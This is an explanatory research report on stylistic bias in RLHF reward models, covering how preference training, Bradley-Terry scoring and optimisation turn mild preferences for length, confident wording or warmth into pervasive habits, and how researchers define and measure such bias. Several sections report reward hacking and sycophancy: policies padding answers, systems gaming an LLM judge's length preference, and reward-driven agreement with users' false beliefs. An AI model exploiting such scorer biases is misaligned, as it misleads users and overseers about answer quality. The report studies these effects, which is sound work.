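# Stylistic bias in reward models: what it means to prefer long, assertive or emotionally toned text

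## What a reward model does and which styles it may favour

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, so that it gives higher rewards to responses people are more likely to prefer. They then use the rewards to train another language model, the policy, which writes answers for users. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since the policy learns to write whatever earns a high reward, any regular pattern in the rewards can end up in its writing, including patterns in wording that have little to do with substance.

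Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and four answers to it:

- Short and correct: "The capital of Australia is Canberra."
- Padded and correct: "Australia is a large country with many cities and, like other countries, it has a capital. To come to the question of which city that is: the capital of Australia is Canberra."
- Hedged and correct: "I could be wrong, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra."
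- Confident and wrong: "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney."

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking for any reward model that can tell right from wrong on the task. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer should come last. The confident "Sydney" therefore belongs below the hesitant "Sydney", which at least warns the reader. The paper also proposes that padding should not change the reward when correctness is the same, so the short and the padded answer tie for first place. Putting the short one ahead because it saves the reader time would add a second standard besides correctness.

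Actual reward models don't reliably follow this order. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

### From choices to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Often a person, called a rater, marks them. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, "Definitely Sydney" chosen over "Melbourne, perhaps" is a valid preference pair, and a rater who doesn't know that the answer is Canberra could easily produce it.

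Raters often mark how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. A response rated slightly better then counts the same as one rated much better. The choices also don't always come from raters. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets: human comparisons of long answers, pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and conversations in which a language model was instructed to write the worse response. In all three, the longer response won slightly more than half the time.

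A preference pair records which answer the rater chose, but not why. A rater who picked the padded Canberra answer over the short one may have found it friendlier, or may have skimmed both and assumed the longer one was more careful.

To turn such wins into scores, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number. They then fit that number with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and links scores to the outcomes of pairwise contests:

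P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the padded answer scores 1.5 and the short one 1.0. The gap is 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1 / 1.61 is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the padded answer about 62% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 101.0 would also give 62% because, as Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters.

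Training lowers the loss, a penalty equal to −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the pairs. If the padded answer scores half a point higher than the short one, the loss for that pair is 0.47 when the rater chose the padded answer and 0.97 when the rater chose the short one. If raters chose the padded answer 62% of the time across many such pairs, the average loss is lowest when the gap in scores is about 0.5, so training will push the gap to roughly that size. The gap reflects how often raters chose each answer, regardless of whether they had good reasons.

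### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This does not change either model's weights.

In RLHF proper, developers adjust the policy itself so that its responses earn more reward. Left to chase reward alone, a policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

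average reward − (1/β) × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert describes the penalty as a punishment for putting probability on text that the starting model would not write. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less drift costs and the harder the policy goes after reward.

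Either use can turn a mild preference in the score into a nearly constant pattern in the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the mathematics. The best policy under the objective above multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

For example, if the starting model pads half of its answers, padded answers score 0.5 higher, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the odds of padding grow by a factor of e^(0.5β). At β = 1 the policy pads 62% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred padding. With the same rater preference but stronger pressure, it pads 88% of the time at β = 4 and more than 99% at β = 10.

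The drift penalty does little to prevent padding. The starting model already padded half of its answers, so a policy that pads all of them has a drift of only log 2, or about 0.69, however long the padding is. The penalty works much better against gibberish, because the starting model would almost never write it.

Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. If padding were the only thing that affected the score, the best of four samples would be padded 94% of the time, since a short sample would be selected only when all four were short. Real scores also vary for other reasons. If that other variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 samples is padded roughly 70% of the time.

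Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes any trait of a response more common when the trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward responses. How much more common it can become depends on how much the starting model's responses vary in that trait. A trait that the starting model almost never or almost always shows cannot become much more common under moderate optimisation pressure. Length seems easy to shift, because a policy's answers to one prompt nearly always differ in length. The proofs assume perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

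Their experiments were on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave answers that agreed with the false belief a higher average score than answers that corrected it. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

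### Length, assertiveness and emotional tone

A style marker is a measurable feature of how a response is worded or laid out, such as its use of bullet points or emojis. The markers most relevant to this report are length, assertiveness and emotional tone.

Length is the number of words in a response, or of tokens, the word pieces that language models process. Assertiveness is how confidently a response states its claims, whether or not they are true. "Definitely" raises it, and a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly" lowers it. Emotional tone is the feeling that the wording expresses, regardless of how pleasant the topic is, so a reply about a wedding can be flat.

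*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each stylistic marker with the same false claim, that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. One version opens with a remark about a detailed examination of the decimal values, which adds length but no argument. Another begins with "Undoubtedly". A third calls the false claim wonderful and exciting, while the correct answer beside it opens with "Regrettably". A scorer that prefers any of these versions to the correct answer because of the wording is giving style more weight than correctness.

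In actual sentences, changing one stylistic marker often changes another. The hedge in the Canberra example makes the answer less assertive and also seven words longer, so a reward model might score it lower because of the doubt or higher because of the length. In principle, though, a writer can change one marker and leave the others alone, and *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users' preferences, treats verbosity, confidence and warmth as largely independent dimensions.

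*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a likely reason why reward models favour length. Longer responses in the training data tend to be more comprehensive, so length is a rough sign of something raters want. That sign is misleading when a response is long but says little. Assertiveness may be a similar sign, if people who know the answer tend to state it flatly. However, in tests by Fein and colleagues, several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for length, marked verbose correct answers down, sometimes below concise wrong ones.

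### Reward models and LLM judges

Much of the research on style concerns a different kind of scorer, the LLM judge, which is a language model given written instructions to compare or score responses in a rater's place. It answers in text, often with its reasons. Its standard is partly written in the prompt, where people can read and edit it. For example, one widely used judge prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes an instruction not to let the length of the responses influence the evaluation. An ordinary reward model takes no such instruction. It learns its standard from preference pairs and stores it in its weights, so developers who want a different standard usually have to change the data or alter the model.

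A judge told to ignore length may still fail to do so. Zhou and colleagues tested both reward models and judges, and found that both made more mistakes when the worse response had the more attractive style. But a result for one may not apply to the other, since a reward model's preference for long answers could come from its preference pairs, while a judge's could come from its general training.

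The boundary between reward models and LLM judges has also become less sharp. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes a scorer that is trained on preference pairs but reasons before giving a verdict, as an LLM judge would. It compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the reward is a Bradley-Terry win rate computed from its confidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning conventional reward models. On tasks that no simple program can check, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and training improves its judging along with its answers. Findings about single-score reward models therefore don't establish how these newer scorers treat style. But a scorer trained on preference pairs still learns from the same kind of votes, which is a reason to suspect similar biases.

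### Why the question matters

A reward model stands in for what people want from an answer, and a policy can raise its reward by changing how it writes without answering any better. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning always takes the easiest route to reward, and adding a paragraph is easier than answering a hard question correctly. In one of the settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, nearly all of the policy's gain in reward came from longer answers. Word choice can be rewarded too. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that a reward signal had scored responses with these words above otherwise similar ones. The signal was used to train a "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*,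 yet the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. That decision was easy because few users want these words in their answers. Length is harder to deal with because, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, the extra length may come from extra information.

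## When a preference for a style is a bias

Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what counts as a good answer. A reward model has a stylistic bias when a style marker systematically affects the reward in a way that the chosen standard of task quality does not justify. Task quality means how well a response does what the prompt asks, by some stated measure such as correctness or usefulness. Researchers have used at least four standards, and the same reward model can be biased under one but not under another.

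### Four standards

The strictest standard is equal quality: if two answers do the task equally well, a difference in style should not change how they score. Zhou and colleagues state it formally. Let Q be how well each response does what the instruction asks. An ideal verdict depends on nothing else:

verdict = f(Q)

Actual verdicts may also depend on Z, the task-irrelevant attributes of the responses, such as verbosity or tone, and on C, the context of the judgment, such as the order in which the responses appear:

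verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

A scorer is biased if changes in Z or C systematically change the verdict while Q stays the same.

Some wrong verdicts are not biases in this sense, because the scorer misjudges Q for lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues call these judgment errors. In one of their examples, the question is the square root of 36, and the wrong response gives 7, explaining that 7 times 7 equals 36. A scorer that prefers this response has missed a false multiplication, and style may have played no part. Earlier benchmarks labelled such failures biases.

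Removing "definitely" from "Definitely Sydney" is a way to tell the two apart. If the scorer still ranks Sydney above Canberra, it has made an error about Australia. If it now ranks Canberra higher, the confident wording had changed the result. Zhou and colleagues use the same logic to measure bias, counting only the cases that a scorer judged correctly before they changed the style.

The distinction is harder to draw when the scorer doesn't know the right answer. A scorer that can't tell which city is the capital may judge the answers by how confident they sound. That is sensible if confident answers are usually right, but it is still a bias under the equal-quality standard, because the wording changes the score without changing the quality.

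Judging whether two responses are equally good also requires someone to decide which attributes are irrelevant to quality. Zhou and colleagues define length bias as favouring longer responses of comparable or lower quality, but they define assertiveness bias as favouring confident answers over hedged ones, with no condition about quality. Taken literally, the second definition would make preferring "Canberra" to "Canberra, possibly" as the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" a bias, which seems too strict.

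*Reward Bias Substitution* starts from statistics instead. Its definition assumes a true reward R, the score that a response really deserves, and a list of measurable features such as length, hedging and agreement with the user. A feature is spurious if it adds nothing to a prediction of the true reward from the prompt and the other features:

E[R | prompt, all features] = E[R | prompt, all features except this one]

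Here E[R | …] is the average true reward among responses that match in everything after the bar. Length is spurious if long and short answers to the same prompt deserve the same reward on average when they match in tone, hedging and everything else on the list. A reward model then has no good reason to use length. If the averages differ, length is "structurally relevant".

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If an answer's true reward is the number of relevant facts in it and the list includes that number, length is spurious, because it doesn't affect the reward once the number of facts is fixed. Without that number on the list, length becomes relevant because longer answers tend to contain more facts, even though the answers and their true rewards haven't changed. Some features also can't vary independently. According to the paper, a very short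 answer has no room for many exclamation marks, so we can't test the effect of adding more while keeping the answer that short.

Statistical irrelevance is also binary, so a partly informative feature usually counts as relevant, even if a reward model gives it far too much weight. The paper's standard example is length, which is evidence of quality but also a proxy for other things. The paper acknowledges that treating such features as relevant makes its definition conservative.

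*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* takes a third approach, comparing reward models with people. The researchers produced two versions of an answer, one with more of some feature, and had reward models and human raters choose between them. A reward model's skew rate is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The human skew rate is the share in which the majority of three votes favors that version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. An ideal reward model would have a skew rate close to people's and no miscalibration.

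Measuring this bias requires both the difference in skew and the rate of disagreement. If a reward model and the raters each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, their skews match, but they could still disagree on 80 of the pairs. In that case, only the model would prefer the longer version in 40 pairs, and only the raters would in another 40. Across the five features in the study, which included length, jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

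If the standard is agreement with people, a preference that a scorer shares with them is not a bias. But a scorer can agree with people about ordinary answers and disagree with them about answers written to raise its score. This seems to have happened with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first because people had similar biases on the data they analysed. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it became clear that systems could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Telling one GPT-4 model to be concise gave it a win rate of 22.9%, and telling it to be detailed gave it 64.3%.

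A simple rule can also agree with raters more often than not. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses test data in which raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A program that only counted words and picked the longer answer would agree with them that often.

The last standard gives priority to correctness. Fein and colleagues write their ranking as

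r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

where C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an added expression of uncertainty. The middle inequality keeps a wrong answer from beating a right one when both are hedged, and together the three keep any wrong answer in the ranking from beating any right one. Wording may still matter among answers that are equally correct, but in opposite directions for right and wrong ones. A reward model with a fixed bonus or penalty for hedging therefore can't satisfy the ranking. A fixed bonus would put hedged right answers above direct ones, and a fixed penalty would put blunt wrong answers above hedged ones.

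Under Fein and colleagues' rule, padding should not change the reward between equally correct answers. The aim is to stop a wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one just because it is wordier. A looser rule would also achieve this, by letting style decide between equally correct answers but never letting it raise a wrong answer above a correct one.

### One reward, different verdicts

Consider an invented reward model that gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 for each token:

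r = 2 × correct + 0.01 × tokens

A wrong answer of 300 tokens scores 3.0 and a correct answer of 50 tokens scores 2.5. Any wrong answer more than 200 tokens longer than a correct one scores higher, so this reward model does not give correctness priority over length.

Capping the length bonus at 1.9 would fix that, because no wrong answer could score more than 1.9 and no correct answer less than 2. But the capped version still fails the equal-quality test if quality means correctness alone, because a correct answer of 150 tokens scores one point more than a correct answer of 50. Even a bonus of 0.0001 per token is a bias under that test, although a wrong answer would need more than 20,000 extra tokens to outscore a correct one.

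Whether the original reward model relies on a spurious feature depends on the true reward. Suppose longer answers tend to explain a little more, and the true reward is 2 × correct + 0.002 × tokens. Length is then relevant, so it isn't spurious under the definition in *Reward Bias Substitution*, even though the reward model gives it five times its proper weight. The true reward is 0.6 for the long wrong answer and 2.1 for the short correct one, but the reward model ranks the long wrong answer higher.

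If the standard is agreement with human raters, whether a reward model is biased depends on what those raters choose. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 predicts that raters will choose the long wrong answer 62% of the time. If they do, perhaps because few of them know the right answer, the reward model predicts their choices accurately and is not biased by this standard. For two correct answers that differ by 100 tokens, the formula predicts that raters will choose the longer one 73% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, the reward model favours length more than they do.

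Which standard to use depends on what one wants to know. A developer checking whether a reward model has learned the votes should use human agreement as the standard. If users will act on the answers, the standard should be at least priority of correctness. Equal quality is the easiest to test by experiment, since a researcher can change the wording and measure how the score changes, but someone must first decide what quality includes, and that decision differs for length, hedges and emotional tone.

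### When a longer answer deserves more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make the best case for rewarding length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the evaluator accepts the response. It covers qualities like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

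With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, and concise answers did worse. But an answer pasted three times in a row, which adds length without adding information, tended to lose to a single copy. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers do better mainly because they contain more information.

The basic idea seems right, although the pasted answers aren't a clean test of length and conditional entropy doesn't measure usefulness. Repetition is a fault in its own right, and an irrelevant anecdote raises conditional entropy because it is hard to predict. The idea suggests separating two effects of length on the score. The total effect is the change in score when an answer gets longer and everything that normally comes with length changes too, including the facts and examples. The direct effect at fixed information is the change in score when the answer gets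 longer but tells the reader nothing more.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each relevant fact and 0.002 for each token, and a writer extends an answer from 100 tokens to 300, adding three facts. The total effect of the extension is 3.4 points, of which 3 come from the facts and 0.4 is the direct effect of length. If the prompt asks for those facts, only the 0.4 could be bias, and even that might be fair if the extra words make the facts easier to follow.

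Comparing naturally occurring long and short answers mixes the effect of length with the effect of content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) separate the two by constructing some training pairs that differ in length but have similar content, and others that differ in content but have similar length. *CoLD* (2025) deals with models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. It measures the effect of length with correctness fixed at a baseline value, then subtracts this from the total effect on the score to get the effect of correctness. This gives a single answer only if length affects the scores of right and wrong steps equally. If extra words raise the score of wrong steps but not of right ones, the direct effect of length depends on which kind of step the researcher uses as the baseline.

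Dubois and colleagues also estimate a direct effect, but of which model wrote the answers rather than of length. They ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict partly through length, and they want to remove that influence. Removing it also removes the credit for any information that comes with length. That is reasonable for a leaderboard that developers can game with padding, but it doesn't show that the credit was undeserved. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes longer answers than the baseline, the data can't show how good its answers would be at the baseline's length.

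Extra information doesn't always justify a higher score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes models that, when judging answers about images, tend to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% on data where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If a reward model had the same bias, measuring only the direct effect of length would miss it.

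How much information is enough depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia may want one word, or may want to know why it isn't Sydney. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is ill-defined for many queries, and proposes evaluating models on prompts that state it. If a prompt asks for one sentence, length is part of the task, and a reward model should not ignore it. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, by Bu, Huo and colleagues, similarly argues that earlier corrections for length bias neglected the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences.

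### What a hedge tells the reader

A hedge has content of its own. "The capital is Canberra" and "I think the capital is Canberra" make the same claim about Australia, but "I think" also indicates how far the reader should rely on it.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) instead holds that a robust judge should reach the same verdict with or without phrases such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure", because they express a degree of confidence without affecting whether the output is correct. That standard is fair for the paper's judges, which had to decide whether an answer was correct or which of two answers was. People who did this task went by correctness, while most of the LLM judges tended to mark hedged answers down. But a reward model usually has the broader task of predicting which answer people will prefer, and someone about to act on an answer has good reason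 to care how reliable it is.

The usual standard for stated confidence is calibration. As Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, explain it, predictions made with 45% confidence should be right 45 times out of 100 on average. One way to score individual claims is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For a claim that is right 60% of the time, the expected scores are:

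- Saying 0.9: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33
- Saying 0.6: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

A speaker who states confidence q in a claim that is right with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The p(1 − p) term comes from the uncertainty of the claim, and no choice of words can reduce it. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is the same whether the speaker is overconfident or underconfident by a given amount. If p is 0.6, saying 0.3 and saying 0.9 both score 0.33. The Brier score therefore doesn't reward hedging everything. For a claim that is right 95% of the time, saying 0.6 scores 0.17, while saying 0.95 scores about 0.05.

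By the same reasoning, Fein and colleagues' ranking isn't enough to produce calibrated answers, since it fixes the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Suppose that, compared with hedged wording, direct wording raises the score of a right answer by *a* points and lowers the score of a wrong answer by *b* points. For a claim that is right with probability *p*, direct wording scores higher on average if *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, so *p* must be greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the policy gets the highest average score by being direct whenever a claim is more likely to be right than wrong, so it will state a claim with a 60% chance of being right as plain fact. If *b* is three times *a*, it will hedge any claim with less than a 75% chance of being right. A reward based on the Brier score has this three-to-one ratio if direct wording stands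 for a probability of 0.9 and hedged wording for 0.6.

Ordinary hedges are much vaguer than numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Hedges also have social uses. A speaker who is sure you misunderstood can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" to be polite. The calibration argument doesn't apply to such hedges, and a preference for or against them is closer to a preference about manners.

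It is also not enough for a model's internal probabilities to be accurate, because its wording, which is what a reward model scores, can still overstate its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, which is perfect calibration. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time.

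A preference for confident wording is fair to the extent that it matches how reliable the claim is. It is a bias if the reward model adds the same bonus for a well-supported fact and for a guess. A test that compares responses of equal quality can't distinguish these cases if it measures quality only by correctness, and it would even classify a penalty for an unfounded "definitely" as bias. To avoid that, the measure of quality has to include how well the stated confidence fits the evidence.

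### Tone that the prompt calls for

Whether a preference for a style is a bias depends on the prompt, and this is easier to see with emotional tone. Suppose a user asks for a short note to a colleague whose father has died. "I'm so sorry about your father, and I'm thinking of you all" is a good note. "I note that your father has died" is a bad one because of its tone. If the user asks whether 0.9 is greater than 0.11, warmth adds nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, Q is how well a response satisfies a particular instruction, so warmth can belong to Q for the condolence note and to Z for the decimals.

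Many requests fall somewhere in between. A patient who is frightened by a symptom wants accurate information and probably some kindness. DeVilling cites a 2023 comparison of chatbot and physician answers to patients' questions, in which evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers for their quality and empathy, but the researchers did not separately assess accuracy. The evaluators may have been right to value empathy, but their preference is not evidence that the medical content was correct.

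More feeling isn't always better, even when the subject is emotional. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which looked for features of responses that predict people's choices, described an empathetic response as one that demonstrates an understanding of the user's emotional state. A cheerful reply to news of a death is full of feeling but doesn't fit that description. A reward model's preference for warmth is therefore a bias if it stays the same whatever the prompt. A model that gave every warm answer the same bonus would correctly rank a warm condolence note above a cold one, and its bias would show only on prompts where warmth is out of place.

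### If people like a style, is it part of quality?

The argument so far has assumed that quality is more than what people like. One can deny this, since the loss that trains a reward model contains no term for truth or calibration. If people keep choosing the longer, warmer or more confident answer, then perhaps length, warmth and confidence are part of what makes an answer good, as sweetness is part of what makes a dessert good. On this view, researchers who call such a preference a bias are putting their own taste above users' taste.

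Work against length bias often gives this objection some support, because it ultimately relies on people's votes. Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, as a "silver standard". They defend their length correction partly by noting that it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Even if the objection is right, it only justifies as much preference for a style as people have. It does not justify a reward model that favours long answers more than its raters did. It also makes it hard to justify a policy that has learned to pad 99% of its answers from raters who chose padding 62% of the time, because those raters often preferred the shorter answer.

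A rater's choice between two responses may also be a poor guide to what the rater wants. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better or more comprehensive answers, even though their true preference may be for a concise and accurate one. Confidence can also mislead raters. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while hedged statements led to more resilient trust. A rater who picks "Definitely Sydney" and then learns that Australia's capital is Canberra would presumably want to change their choice.

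This suggests distinguishing taste from mistake by telling raters which answer is correct, giving them time to read both, and asking again which they prefer. A defender of the objection could accept this test and define quality as whatever people prefer on reflection. That avoids most of the difficulty, but it changes the original position, because the votes in ordinary preference data are mostly first impressions.

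Even on reflection, people can also like an answer that leaves them worse informed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. If quality is whatever people like, then agreeing with a user's false belief makes an answer better. Few people would accept that standard for their own factual questions.

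DeVilling goes too far in arguing that RLHF rewards satisfaction in a way that gives truth no influence on training. Raters often recognise a correct answer and choose it for that reason, so correctness does raise the reward. But raters also like other qualities, and these are most likely to outweigh correctness when raters can't check the facts.

Whether a preference for a style is a bias also depends on whose taste counts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not carelessness. The paper also cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which the principle of preferring neutrality to information reproduced 58.0% of the relevant human labels in one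 and 40.8% in the other. A style that one group of raters sees as quality may be a nuisance to another, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score has to compromise between them.

The objection still limits what researchers can fairly call a bias. If two answers are equally true, informative and honest about their uncertainty, only people's preferences can decide between them, and a reward model that follows those preferences is working as intended. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, reward models strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Calling that preference a bias would require another reason, such as evidence that lists leave out the connections between points. Similarly, a user who already knows that the capital is Canberra and prefers the padded answer because it sounds friendlier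 has not made a mistake.

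## How length, assertiveness and emotional tone are measured

Researchers testing a reward model for stylistic bias can measure length with a simple count. Assertiveness and emotional tone depend on how people read the wording, so researchers have measured them with phrase lists, human ratings, trained classifiers and prompted language models. These instruments can disagree about the same answer, so researchers may find a bias with one that they would have missed with another.

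### Length

Researchers measure length in words, tokens or characters. Fein and colleagues counted words. Their concise correct answers to school maths problems averaged 171 words, and the verbose ones 477. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* counted tokens. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, counted characters.

An answer's token count depends on the model, because each family of models has its own vocabulary. Google's Gemma has about 256,000 word pieces and Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000 (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). Character counts don't depend on the model, but they give more weight to long words, so a technical answer looks longer than a plain one with the same number of words.

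Researchers also have to decide how to compare two lengths. Twenty extra tokens double a 20-token answer but are hardly noticeable in a 500-token one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore divide the difference between two answers by their sum:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

- 520 tokens against 500: 20 / 1,020 ≈ 0.02
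- 40 tokens against 20: 20 / 60 ≈ 0.33

The gap in length between two responses, A and B, can be measured by subtracting B's length from A's and dividing by the sum of the two lengths. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the ratio of the lengths. If A is k times as long as B, the result is (k − 1) / (k + 1), which is about 0.33 when A is twice as long.

That is reasonable if people notice proportions, but it hides how much extra text there is to read. Going from 500 tokens to 1,000 also gives 0.33, although the reader has 500 more tokens to read instead of 20. The measure could also obscure a simple bias. If a reward model adds 0.01 points for every token, the longer answer gains 0.2 points in both of the pairs above. The raw difference in length is the same in both pairs, but the normalised difference would make the reward model seem much more sensitive to length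 in one pair than in the other.

A word count measures a text's length but not what the extra words contribute. An example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* expands a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise to 41 words. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a mention of cortisol. It also says people "may experience" the benefits, while the short version states them without hedging. The long version is therefore more detailed, more technical and more hedged.

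### Assertiveness

The simplest way to measure assertiveness is to search the text for phrases from a list. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built such a list from the answers of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models. They read answers, wrote search patterns for expressions of certainty and doubt, and checked samples of 100 by hand, repeating the process six times until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. This gave them 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 105 weakeners, such as "I'm not sure".

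With such a list, anyone can see why an answer got its score. But a simple search can wrongly count "possible" inside "impossible" or "certain" inside "not certain". Ulmer and colleagues subtracted cases like these when they counted such markers in training data, but most of the markers they found in three of their four instruction datasets were still neutral or ambiguous. A list also misses any phrase that isn't on it, so *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020) used a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled answers instead.

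A more basic problem is that most answers contain no marker of confidence or doubt. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked questions without requesting a confidence level, only about 5% of the answers had one. Participants in one of their experiments were about as willing to rely on plain statements as on strengthened ones. Readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a study that treats "The capital is Canberra" as neutral, halfway between "It's definitely Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra", will underestimate how assertive ordinary answers are.

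Researchers can avoid having to interpret hedging phrases by adding a stated confidence level to an answer. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to otherwise identical answers. These labels are precise, but chatbots rarely write that way, and a reward model unaffected by such labels might still penalise "I think". In a separate test, they used the fixed opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which is closer to normal writing but covers only one kind of hedge. Ulmer and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey of 53 publications on how language models express uncertainty, where 61% of the methods used numbers and only 19% worked the uncertainty naturally into the answer.

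Human ratings can capture the effect of a whole answer, including a confident tone that comes from no particular phrase. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people rate assertiveness from 1 to 5, but they asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A careful answer that admits its weak points can be persuasive without being assertive, so it's unclear what a high rating means.

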